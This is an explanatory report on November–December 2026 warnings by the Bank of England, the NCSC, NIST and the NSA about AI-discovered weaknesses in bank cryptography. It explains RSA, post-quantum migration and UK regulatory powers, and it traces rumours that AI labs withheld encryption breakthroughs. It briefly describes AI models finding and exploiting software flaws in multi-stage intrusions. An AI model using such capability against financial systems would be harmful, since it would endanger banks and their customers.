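# Central bank warnings about AI and bank encryption, November and December 2026

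## What does cryptography do for banks, and who oversees it?

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data secret and prove who sent it. Banks use it for nearly everything they do over a network. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) lists customer authentication, confidential communications, transaction checks and the exchange of information between institutions. In late November 2026, the Guardian reported that AI companies might be holding back mathematical discoveries that weaken this cryptography. Around the same time, the Bank of England told financial firms to prioritize replacing it, and supervisors in other countries also issued warnings.

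The replacement mostly concerns one kind of cryptography, the public-key kind. What it does, and why anyone thinks it safe, needs some explaining first.

### Shared keys and public keys

The older kind of cipher is symmetric, which means the sender and receiver use the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The usual choice today is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which puts data through repeated rounds of substitution and mixing. It is fast, and an attacker who can do no better than guess a 128-bit key has a 39-digit number of possibilities to try. But both sides need the key before they can start, and a bank cannot hand a secret key in person to everyone who opens its website.

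Public-key cryptography, which dates from the 1970s, gets round this. Each party has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. A calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse links the two. For example, multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3233 takes a few seconds on paper. Someone who sees only 3233 and tries dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, will fail fifteen times before reaching 53. A computer can do that instantly, but RSA, a widely used public-key system that relies on the difficulty of factoring, commonly uses numbers 617 digits long. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen number of that size in any useful time.

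The small numbers are enough for a toy version of RSA. The owner publishes 3233 and a second number, 17. A stranger who wants to send the message 65 raises it to the 17th power and divides by 3233. The remainder, 2790, is the encrypted message. To decrypt it, the owner raises 2790 to the power of a private number, 2753, and divides by 3233. The remainder is 65, the original message.

The owner calculates the private number from the two prime factors, 61 and 53. The owner subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results (60 × 52 = 3120), then finds a number that, when multiplied by 17, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3120. That number is 2753. Anyone who can factor 3233 into 61 and 53 can do the same calculation and get the private key.

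The holder of a private key can use the same numbers to make a digital signature, which proves that a message came from them and that nobody altered it. The holder applies the private number to 2790 and publishes the result, 65. Anybody can apply 17 to 65, get 2790, and conclude that the holder of the private key produced the signature. Real systems sign a short fingerprint of the message, called a hash, so changing one digit of a payment makes the check fail.

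Elliptic-curve systems do these jobs using a different hard problem. The owner starts from a known point on a curve, applies a rule for adding points a secret number of times, and publishes the resulting point. Recovering the secret number is an instance of the discrete logarithm problem. The keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, which suits phones and busy web servers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) divides traditional public-key algorithms into those based on factoring and those based on discrete logarithms. In November 2023 the NCSC's *Next steps in preparing for post-quantum cryptography* gave their main uses as agreeing a shared key and signing.

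### One payment, from login to settlement

Suppose a customer uses her bank's website to send £200 to a builder who uses a different bank. The details vary by bank, but a typical payment goes roughly like this.

Her browser opens a connection using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web pages. The browser and the bank's server send each other temporary elliptic-curve public keys. Each combines its own private key with the other's public key to compute the same secret, which never crosses the network. The server also signs the exchange with a long-term private key, either RSA or elliptic-curve. It sends a certificate too, in which an outside company called a certificate authority has signed a statement that the matching public key belongs to the bank. The browser checks both signatures. From then on, both sides use keys derived from the shared secret to encrypt everything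 they send each other with a symmetric cipher such as AES.

Her password travels inside that channel. UK rules generally require a second proof as well, and its form varies by bank. If she approves the login in the bank's app, her phone may sign a challenge from the bank using a private key held in protected hardware. If she types in a code from a card reader, the code comes from a symmetric key that her card and the bank share.

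She enters the amount and the builder's account details, and the app may sign those too, so nobody can swap the account number on the way. Her bank asks the builder's bank whether the name fits the account, over a connection where both banks present certificates. It then sends a payment message to Faster Payments, the UK system for near-instant transfers, over a link encrypted with a symmetric cipher. To show the message is genuine, the bank attaches a digital signature or a message authentication code, a tag that only holders of a shared symmetric key can compute.

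The builder sees the money within seconds, before the two banks settle with each other. Faster Payments adds up what each bank owes the rest. The Bank of England then moves the net amounts between the banks' accounts with it several times each working day. Instructions for settlement at the Bank typically travel over SWIFT, the banks' messaging network, where senders sign with private keys and symmetric ciphers again protect the traffic.

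Symmetric ciphers encrypt nearly all the data, while public-key cryptography sets up most of the connections and verifies the other party's identity. Even a sound symmetric cipher is no help if the public-key part fails. An attacker who can work out the secret from the opening exchange can also get the AES key. One who can forge signatures can impersonate the bank to its customers or, in some designs, a customer to the bank.

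### A hardness that nobody has proved

All of this depends on nobody having a fast way to factor large numbers or compute discrete logarithms. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. People are confident because mathematicians have searched for one for decades and published how far they got. That is decent evidence, but a single good idea could still lead to a fast method.

One such idea dates from 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer would solve both problems quickly. Quantum computers calculate with quantum-mechanical effects. In 2023 the NCSC described the existing ones as limited and error-prone, and thought it impossible to predict when one able to break public-key cryptography might arrive. Most official planning has treated such a machine as the threat to public-key cryptography.

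A better method for ordinary computers would do the same damage without new hardware, and probably with less warning, because outsiders can't watch an idea develop the way they can watch engineers build a machine. Such a method broke SIKE, a candidate for the next generation of public-key cryptography that the US standards agency was still considering in July 2022. That summer, two researchers in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, recovered its keys in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Banks were not relying on SIKE, and RSA has withstood far longer study, so the case shows that this type of risk exists but gives little indication of its size.

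Symmetric ciphers have not been proven secure either, but they have less algebraic structure that a discovery might exploit, and quantum computers threaten them much less. The NCSC advised that AES with keys of at least 128 bits can stay in use, along with hash functions such as SHA-256.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed on 3 December 2026 that a new and valid discovery affects algorithms now in use. He declined to say which algorithms, or whether the discovery involves quantum computers, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

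### Post-quantum cryptography

The intended replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which is public-key cryptography that runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers. Like RSA, it depends on an unproved assumption, because its security rests on problems that, in the NCSC's words, "are believed to be intractable" for both kinds of computer. Unlike RSA, it has no known quantum attack good enough to break it in practice.

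The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public process to choose such schemes in 2016, and cryptographers around the world spent years trying to break the candidates. NIST issued its first three finished standards on 13 August 2024. NIST (2024) described them as protection for everything from confidential email to e-commerce, and encouraged system administrators to start switching to them.

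One of the three, ML-KEM, lets two parties agree a shared key. The other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, make digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where finding the grid point nearest to a given spot appears to be very hard. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions. The NCSC considers it too slow, and its signatures too large, for general use, but well suited to signing software. It is useful partly as a backup, because a discovery about lattices would not affect its security.

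For key agreement, the 2024 standards included no backup to ML-KEM. Schneier (2024), in *NIST Releases First Post-Quantum Encryption Algorithms*, noted that NIST was still evaluating possible backups that use a different type of mathematical problem. A fourth algorithm, for signatures, was also forthcoming.

In October 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out for NIST which existing standards are vulnerable to quantum computers and which ones products will have to move to. The AI company Anthropic then published research that bears on the new schemes. NIST (2026) assessed the research and wrote on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It also said cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections, because AI is supplying ever better tools for analysis. NIST can hold both positions because no one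 has proved that the underlying problems are hard, so confidence in them depends on what people have found so far, and NIST expects people to find things faster.

An attacker can copy encrypted traffic today and store it until somebody can undo the key agreement that protects it, an approach specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later". Upgrading a bank's encryption in 2030 will not protect copies made in 2026. The NCSC expects the attack to be worthwhile only for very high-value information, because storing vast amounts of data for decades is expensive. By that test, data about the builder's £200 would not be worth keeping, but identity records or the affairs of a government client might stay valuable for long enough.

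A future break in cryptography threatens old signatures less than old encrypted data, because a signature forged in 2035 cannot redirect a payment that settled in 2026. The exception is a key that must be trusted for many years, such as the one a device uses to check its software updates. If a bank installs such a device now, the key may still be in use when the break comes, and the NCSC advises thinking about those keys in advance.

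### Who can make a bank act

Two regulators can directly order British banks to act. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers for safety and soundness. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a separate body, oversees the treatment of customers and market conduct. Parliament has given both the power to write binding rules, impose requirements on a single firm and fine it. Their rules already require banks to keep important services running through severe disruption, so a supervisor can press a bank about its cryptography without a new rule specifically on that subject.

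The Bank of England also supervises the systems that banks share: payment systems, clearing houses and the depository that settles securities trades. The payment systems it supervises and their suppliers handle more than £400 billion a day, according to the Bank of England (2026). The Bank can issue legally binding directions to these systems and suppliers. In the period its report covers, it fined Vocalink, which runs the central technology of Faster Payments, £11.9 million for failing to comply fully with a direction. The PRA, which is part of the Bank, supervises the banks that connect to these systems.

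The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is part of the Bank and watches for risks to the whole UK financial system. It publishes its view of them twice a year, as in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025). It works largely through the other regulators. It can direct the PRA and FCA to use a short list of tools, such as extra capital requirements. On other matters it can make recommendations to them, which they must either follow or explain why they haven't. In 2025 it used a recommendation to loosen how a limit on large mortgages applies to individual lenders. When the FPC tells firms that they should do something about cryptography, a bank that did nothing would not be breaking a rule by that alone, but it would have to answer to the PRA.

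The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It advises on cyber security and sets the national timetable for moving to post-quantum cryptography, but it cannot order banks to follow that timetable. The trade site Design & Reuse quotes an NCSC official on working with departments to build strategies that "don't rely on enforcement". The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates finance ministries, central banks and regulators across the major economies. Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, chairs it. The FSB's recommendations do not legally bind its members, and it has no power over individual banks.

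A good part of a bank's cryptography runs on systems owned by suppliers, especially cloud companies, which complicates oversight. A newer regime lets the financial regulators oversee "critical third parties" directly. In June 2026 the Bank of England still listed putting the regime into operation among its aims for the year ahead, subject to the Treasury designating the companies.

### The timetable before November 2026

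The NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*, published on 20 March 2025, gives organisations until 2028 to identify which cryptographic services need upgrading and to build a plan. From 2028 to 2031 they carry out the high-priority upgrades and refine the plan. From 2031 to 2035 they complete the move to post-quantum cryptography for all systems, services and products.

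techUK's *National Cyber Security publishes timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* (2025), from the technology industry's trade body, adds that the work before 2028 includes a full search for everything that depends on cryptography. It describes the timelines as "indicative", and reports that a few less common technologies may struggle to meet 2035. The middle date is tighter than it sounds. In December 2026 the NCSC told organisations to aim to finish their highest-priority actions by 1 January 2031, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*, so the year 2031 itself is not part of the allowance. None of the dates had moved.

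The NCSC set a long schedule because it wanted a controlled migration, as rushed work leaves security gaps of its own, and because it expected some larger organisations to need significant investment. Its 2023 guidance had gone further, saying that upgrades could fit into the usual cycle of replacing technology. The NCSC wrote both documents with quantum computers in mind, but a mathematical discovery that works on ordinary machines could arrive well before 2035, or before 2028.

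## What did the Guardian report, and what have the AI companies disclosed?

On 28 November 2026 the Guardian reported that experts feared AI companies had already made such a discovery and were keeping it quiet. No company had confirmed one. The story drew on a blog post by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who used to work at OpenAI. Within a week it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told the US government about weaknesses in encryption. They have not published those findings. Anthropic's main published result concerns the post-quantum replacements and does not weaken RSA or elliptic curves.

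### The mathematics that made the rumour believable

Anthropic had already published two results on breaking cryptography on 28 July. They came from Claude Mythos, a model it had not yet made public. Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer, discussed them the next day in *some notes about anthropics new results* and thought them very different in quality. One was an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK. The other improved on earlier attacks against a version of AES with fewer rounds of mixing than the real cipher. It did not break the full AES that banks use, but cryptographers study reduced versions to see how much safety margin the full one has.

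By November AI models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x had a 1 in ln x chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, there would be about 78,627 primes below a million. The true count is 78,498, which is 129 fewer. The original hypothesis is, roughly, that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number counted up to. The square root of a million is 1,000.

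*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library then verified the proof, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

The proof gives nobody a way to factor numbers, including the products of primes used in RSA keys. Anyone designing an attack could already have assumed the hypothesis was true and tried the attack out. The proof did change people's sense of how fast AI was moving. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in about 2035. The NCSC's migration timetable also ends in 2035.

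Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebra problem, VP and VNP, are different. A small grid of numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, illustrates the difference. Its determinant is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For a grid of 30 rows and 30 columns, each combines about 10³² products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gets the determinant in about 20,000 steps, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

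In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent, at least for calculations that only add and multiply. Both companies proved his conjecture on 23 November and supplied Lean code. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) explains that the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, though the proofs do not establish exponential growth. Anthropic's bound is slightly stronger.

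If anything, a result like this is good news for cryptography, because it shows that a problem is hard. It made the rumour more believable only because a model that can prove there is no fast method for one problem might well find a fast method for another.

There were already examples of that. Multiplying two large grids of numbers by the method taught in school takes a number of steps that grows as the cube of their size. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. OpenAI published a method on 6 October 2026 that lowered it to 2.25, and on 24 November proved that no method can lower it further. For grids of 1,000 rows, ignoring fixed overheads, OpenAI's method takes fewer than six million steps, compared with a billion for the school method.

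The recent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Aaronson credits to OpenAI and Anthropic, is even closer to the banks' situation. Computer scientists had long assumed, without proof, that a standard family of logic puzzles takes exponential time to solve. Much other work relied on that assumption, which turned out to be false. Banks rely on a similar assumption about factoring, although the refutation doesn't imply that the factoring assumption is also false.

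### What Aaronson wrote

*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), posted on 25 November, is mostly about these theorems. Aaronson discusses cryptography in a few paragraphs near the end because people had been hounding him about it.

He made two claims there. He was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the AI labs were sitting on "one or more bombshells" in this area. He also predicted that AI would keep finding surprising algorithms, some of which would break cryptosystems now in use. He did not claim that the labs had already broken the encryption in use, but readers tended to combine the two claims, which can give that impression.

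He also said that he had neither seen details nor heard directly from anyone at a lab, and that until he did he would be "much, much less confident" about what the bombshells were. He worried that the exact results had become garbled as people passed them on. He told readers who wanted to know whether the signatures protecting their Bitcoin were broken to look elsewhere.

On 25 November, the public evidence was one well-connected scientist's report of what others had told him. Aaronson's report deserves some weight because he knows the field, gave his name, and separated what he was sure of from what he wasn't. But several sources can all be repeating one original source, and he could not rule out that the story had changed as people passed it along.

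Two days later, Aaronson (2026) published *Every call*, a mock phone call from a financial newsletter writer who wants to know which cryptocurrencies to sell. He now had specific information that the labs would soon release a major result in theoretical cryptanalysis, the study of weaknesses in cryptographic systems. It would not put any deployed system in imminent danger. He had also heard endless rumours of other results that would be dangerous if they were real, but he had no specific information about those.

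He gave two reasons for taking the dangerous rumours seriously anyway. Earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at the labs had often turned out to be true, and AI had become so good at mathematics that he thought it would take astonishing luck for every current protocol to survive intact. The second reason is a general expectation that would be just as reasonable if the labs had found nothing yet, so it isn't evidence that they had found something.

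The new theorems don't show that encryption is safe, which the invented caller also asks about. A proof that P differs from NP would establish that some problems with easily checked answers are slow to solve. Cryptography of this kind needs that to be true, but Aaronson pointed out that it isn't enough. Factoring, for example, could still turn out to be easy.

### The story of 28 November

The Guardian published the next day, a Saturday. In Greece, iefimerida.gr's *Guardian* (2026) summarized the story as a warning from experts that secret discoveries by AI companies might threaten banks and governments. The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026) appeared in Pakistan on the same day and seems to be a rewrite of the Guardian's story, though it does not name the newspaper. It quotes Aaronson's "virtually certain" and his caveat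 that he knew little about the details.

The Guardian also quotes three British academics, none of whom claimed to know of a discovery. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, said that people who had thought AI incapable of interesting mathematics were clearly wrong, and that its limits were no longer clear. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey thought it unlikely that any discovery would break encryption "by the end of the week".

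The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy voiced the strongest suspicion, on BBC Radio 4. He said that so many famous problems were being solved, yet nobody was talking about the one that protects electronic secrets. He wondered whether somebody had solved it and everyone had kept quiet because the consequences would be so large. His suspicion is reasonable, but a company that had tried and failed to solve the problem would also be silent.

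The most alarming claim, which also has the weakest source, is that the labs could break public-key cryptography in polynomial time. The News International reported that several unnamed researchers had heard well-attested rumours of this. If true, the work of breaking a key would grow only as a fixed power of its length, so switching to longer keys would add much less protection than it does now. Nothing published since has confirmed the claim. By 5 December, Mowshowitz (2026) had judged in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that, to the best of his understanding, "cracked" was the wrong word. He also thought a lot of the early talk had come from misreading Aaronson.

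The phrase "a few months" did much to make the story sound urgent, but the accounts disagree about who said it. The News International reports that leading experts believe the revelations could disrupt the world's financial security in as little as a few months. *AI Labs Are Sitting on Encryption 'Bombshells,' Top Scientist Warns* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Aaronson as saying nearly the same words. The words do not appear in his posts of 25, 27 or 30 November, none of which gives a timescale for breaking encryption. The Guardian was most likely paraphrasing what experts had told it. Neither account attributes the words to an official.

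The headline also changed the meaning of Faisal's article. According to the body, a result might surface in a few months, but the headline says banks have "months, not years". A theoretical result can become public long before anyone can use it against a bank, and Anthropic released a result of this kind a few days later.

Central banks play a small part in these accounts. Faisal reports that the Bank of England was telling banks to upgrade their cryptography, which fits Andrew Bailey's remarks on 26 November, the day after Aaronson's first post. The News International does not mention the Bank. Neither account reports any central bank confirming that an AI company held a secret discovery. The claim about hidden results came from Aaronson and from researchers repeating rumours, while the advice to upgrade came from the Bank. A reader who saw both together could easily have taken the Bank's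 advice as confirmation of the claim.

### What Anthropic published

The theoretical result came out sooner than Anthropic had planned. Charles Hoskinson, one of many people who had received a briefing on it, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later reveal the title and prove he had known it all along. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the text, but anyone who guesses the right text can confirm the guess, because it produces the same hash. Michael DeBono had two AI models suggest plausible titles until one matched.

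On 30 November, Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) published the title of a paper that offered new quantum algorithms for certain lattice problems. Anthropic had announced the work by the next day. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* described it as a new way to solve a problem behind two forms of post-quantum cryptography, which in theory provides a new way to break them.

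The "ML" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards that NIST issued in 2024, stands for "module lattice". Their security depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors. The task is to recover a list of secret numbers from many published equations involving them, each with a small random error added. School algebra would be enough if the equations were exact, but the errors, combined with hundreds of unknowns, appear to make the problem very hard.

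In the plain version of the problem, the coefficients in the equations are all random, so 512 equations with 512 unknowns need 262,144 separate numbers. The designers of ML-KEM used a repeating pattern instead, so that at its smallest setting 1,024 numbers determine all the rest. The pattern makes calculations faster and keys smaller. ML-KEM's smallest public key is 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 bytes for the smallest in FrodoKEM, a scheme that doesn't use the pattern.

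Cryptographers always knew that the pattern might give an attacker something to work with. Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm that solves the patterned versions in quasi-polynomial time, Aaronson explained. To see roughly what that means, take a problem of size 1,024:

| How the work grows | Steps needed at size 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Polynomial, for example n² | About a million |
| Quasi-polynomial, for example n raised to the power log₂ n | A number with 31 digits |
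| Exponential, for example 2ⁿ | A number with 309 digits |

These are the simplest examples of each kind and don't show how much computation Anthropic's algorithm would actually require. That amount also includes fixed overheads, which Aaronson understood to be so large that the algorithm would be impractical even on a quantum computer able to factor large numbers. He added that researchers very often manage to reduce such overheads.

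He gave two further reasons why the result posed no imminent danger. Exploiting it would require a quantum computer, and systems that already use the affected schemes apparently don't rely on them alone, so an attacker would also have to defeat a second scheme.

He still thought it a huge development because it concerns the schemes that standards bodies have been telling everyone to adopt. He no longer considered them hard for quantum computers to break, and he expected the field to switch to the plain version of the problem and accept the larger keys. When NIST chose the patterned schemes, he had asked people why they would take the extra risk, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. NIST has not drawn the same conclusion and remains confident in its standards.

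None of this supports the version of the rumour that worried banks most. The published result does not affect RSA or elliptic curves, and an ordinary computer cannot run it. If the story had ended on 1 December, it would have been fair to conclude that Aaronson's sources had heard about a real discovery and that others had exaggerated it.

By then, a writer at the Financial Times had called Aaronson's first post "very annoying", and someone on social media had demanded that his university fire him. He replied that he had only answered people's questions as truthfully as he could. He also didn't understand why Anthropic had not released the paper once rumours began, given that it posed no immediate threat.

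### What the companies told governments

On 3 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes, urged government agencies and businesses to upgrade their encryption immediately. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, reported that the warning followed private disclosures by AI companies about "previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption systems". US cybersecurity agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat to cryptography.

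Mowshowitz, drawing on reports in the Financial Times and The Information, wrote that both OpenAI and Anthropic had made the findings behind the warnings, and that these findings were separate from the papers Anthropic had released. The same day, Ollie Whitehouse confirmed for the NCSC that a discovery affects algorithms now in use. Aaronson had therefore been right to treat the published result and the other rumours separately, and at least some of those rumours had some basis.

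OpenAI and Anthropic also joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in a public statement urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* on 3 December. These companies run much of the world's cloud computing and supply most of its browsers and the operating systems on nearly all its phones, so they will have to do much of the work themselves. The statement came two days after Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the leading post-quantum schemes, but the large quantum computer needed for that attack could also break RSA and elliptic curves, and far more easily.

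Around the same time, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, 2026, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*).

The two companies gave their own account on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses they had reported to the government posed no immediate threat to the public.

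Restricting access makes it harder for a criminal to learn of a weakness before banks can fix it, but it also prevents independent cryptographers from testing the assurance that there is no immediate threat. Outsiders could examine the lattice result and work out for themselves how far it was from practical use, whereas the public must rely on what the companies and the government agencies they told say about the private findings.

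Neither the companies nor Whitehouse has said publicly which algorithms the private findings affect. The public accounts also leave open whether an attack would need a quantum computer, how much computing it would take, and whether OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weakness. For a bank, the question about quantum computers matters most, because it may still have years to replace its systems if an attack needs one, but much less time if an ordinary computer is enough. Nothing yet published shows which systems a bank should replace first.

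## What did the Bank of England say in November 2026?

On 26 November 2026, two days before the Guardian's story, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) asked systemically important financial firms to prioritise replacing their cryptography. It made the request alongside the Bank's half-yearly Financial Stability Report. The Bank had been warning about AI for months, but mostly because it expected hackers to use AI to break into computer systems, which is a different problem.

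### Earlier warnings, mostly about hacking

In an earlier paper on its approach to innovation, the Bank of England wrote that quantum computing could soon solve problems beyond today's best computers, and that many financial firms were exploring its use.

The Bank's warnings in 2026 were about AI. In May it issued a joint statement with the FCA and the Treasury, and in July the FPC told firms to act on it. MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026) quotes the FPC's view that AI models were increasingly able to find and exploit software flaws "at greater scale and over multiple stages". The stages matter because a serious break-in usually takes several steps. For example, an attacker might get into an employee's laptop, use it to reach a server, and steal an administrator's password there before getting near the payments. A model that can manage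 only the first step does much less damage.

The July report also dealt with suppliers. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, explains that an attack on a provider that many firms share could disrupt all of them at once, as could a precautionary shutdown by the provider. The Bank's main commitment was to consider AI-driven attacks in a coming consultation on firms' technology. The Bank was also thinking of adding AI scenarios to CBEST and STAR-FS, two schemes in which testers attack a financial firm's systems with its consent.

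These warnings were about software mistakes, which firms can usually correct. In April 2014, for example, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in a program that many websites used for secure connections. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its private key. The mathematics behind the keys was sound. Programmers released a corrected version of the program the same day, and website owners installed it and issued new keys. If somebody finds a fast way to factor large numbers, there will be no corrected version of RSA to install, so a bank and everyone it exchanges messages with will have to change to another scheme.

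Andrew Bailey, the Bank's Governor, wrote to the G20 group of large economies at the end of August. Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, quotes his warning that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* highlights two of them. One is again hacking, as models were getting better at exploiting vulnerabilities. The other, unrelated to computer security, is that concentrated, intertwined investments could lead to a market correction.

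In autumn 2026, Bailey called for rigorous testing of frontier models, according to Ingham's *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (2026), and the Bank flagged cyber threats and $450 billion of AI-related debt. On 28 October the Treasury sent the FPC its remit letter, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (HM Treasury, 2026). In it, the Treasury thanked the committee for its work on AI, including operational resilience and market stability, and welcomed the attention to AI in the committee's new medium-term priorities, but did not mention cryptography.

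Less than a week before the November report, the regulators were still warning about software flaws. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes a set of practices from the PRA, the FCA and the Bank, which had concluded that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it. Banks' security staff therefore already had a lot of work when the FPC also raised cryptography.

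### What the FPC asked for

Cryptography was a small part of the news on 26 November. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) led with the capital that banks must hold against losses, then covered energy prices, government debt and borrowing to fund AI data centres. Overall, the FPC worried that several of these weaknesses could cause trouble at the same time.

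Business Quarter reported that the Bank had identified cryptographic migration, the move to post-quantum cryptography, as a priority when examining risks to financial stability. The FPC addressed its request to systemically important firms (those whose failure or long outage would spread to others), such as the largest banks.

It makes sense to start with them because both ends of a connection have to support the same scheme. If the customer who paid her builder £200 has a bank that has upgraded everything, but the builder's bank has upgraded nothing, any direct link between them still has to use an old scheme. A small bank that upgraded first would have hardly anybody to use its new cryptography with. But a handful of large banks handle most of Britain's everyday payments, so once they and the shared payment systems have moved, most of the traffic can move too.

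The same difficulty helps explain why the FPC proposed a Systemic Resilience Council, which first met on 2 December. The council includes regulators and senior people from financial firms and infrastructure providers, and Business Quarter says its job is to help set shared priorities for resilience. No bank can upgrade a shared payment system alone. If each bank picks its own order of work, all of them will have to keep old schemes running until the last bank has upgraded.

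### AI, quantum computers or both?

It is unclear from the request which danger the FPC had in mind. Post-quantum cryptography is the replacement for RSA and elliptic curves whether the threat is a quantum computer in 2035 or a new factoring method on ordinary computers next spring, so "Make migration a priority" is sensible advice in both cases. In the second case, migration would have to be much faster, and there would need to be a way to keep services running if a scheme failed before its replacement was ready.

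The FPC met on 19 November, as Financial News notes. That was the day before Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis and six days before Scott Aaronson wrote that AI labs were sitting on "bombshells". The committee could have added a passage on cryptography in the week between its meeting and publication, but it is at least as likely that the subject was already on its agenda. The request came before the Guardian's story, so the story cannot have prompted it.

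Bailey spoke about AI on the same day, and the Financial Times reported his remarks, including what AI companies had told him about their models. Those conversations are weak evidence of a hidden discovery. A company whose models were getting much better at mathematics would have good reason to tell a central banker, even if it hadn't found a weakness in any particular encryption scheme.

None of the press accounts that used the phrase "a few months" attributed it to Bailey or anyone else at the Bank. The dates Business Quarter gives for the work are the NCSC's existing ones.

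*Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (Clancy, 2026) reported early on 30 November that the Bank had emphasised the need to move quickly on cryptography at an industry roundtable. The headline's "act now" is stronger than anything in the timetable, which allows until 2028 for planning. The headline attributes the urgency to quantum computers, but a journalist may call any move to post-quantum cryptography "quantum security", whatever the reason for it.

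The Bank may have been reacting to Anthropic's quantum attack on lattice problems, even though the roundtable took place before the attack became public. Anthropic had briefed many people in advance, and a central bank would have been a natural choice.

### Was it the first such request?

The Bank had raised cryptographic updates with firms before 26 November. Some press coverage described that date as the first time it had told them to treat the updates as a priority, which may be right.

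In September 2024 a group of G7 cyber experts, co-chaired by the Bank and the US Treasury, published a statement on quantum computing. The group told financial institutions and authorities to learn about the risk, assess their exposure and draw up a plan. A bank that followed this advice would have had a plan for its cryptography two years before the FPC's request. The NCSC published its timetable in March 2025.

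The 2024 advice let firms put migration behind all their other work, and many had reason to. Replacing cryptography is expensive, customers don't notice it, and the timetable's final date was a decade away. A bank has a limited number of engineers who understand its payment systems, and in their other 2026 warnings, regulators were asking those same engineers to fix software flaws faster. If a bank makes migration a priority, it has to hire more of them or delay something else. The November request was therefore more demanding than the 2024 advice, even though the work itself was the same.

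### How binding is a statement from the FPC?

The FPC's request has no legal force of its own. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*, by Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, describes how the committee became Britain's macroprudential authority, responsible for the financial system as a whole, after the global financial crisis. The committee has strong powers over other regulators but almost none over individual banks.

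| Instrument | Who has to act on it | Could it cover cryptography? |
|---|---|---|
| FPC statement | Nobody, as a matter of law | Yes, and the FPC used this one in November |
| FPC recommendation to the PRA or FCA | The regulator, which must follow it or explain why not | Yes |
| FPC direction to the PRA or FCA | The regulator, which must comply | Not at present |
| PRA supervisory statement | Nobody directly, but supervisors judge firms against it | Yes |
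| PRA rule | Every firm the rule covers | Yes |

The FPC's strongest power is to issue directions, but it can do so only through tools that the Treasury has listed in legislation and Parliament has approved. It could not direct the PRA on cryptography until the Treasury and Parliament added a new tool.

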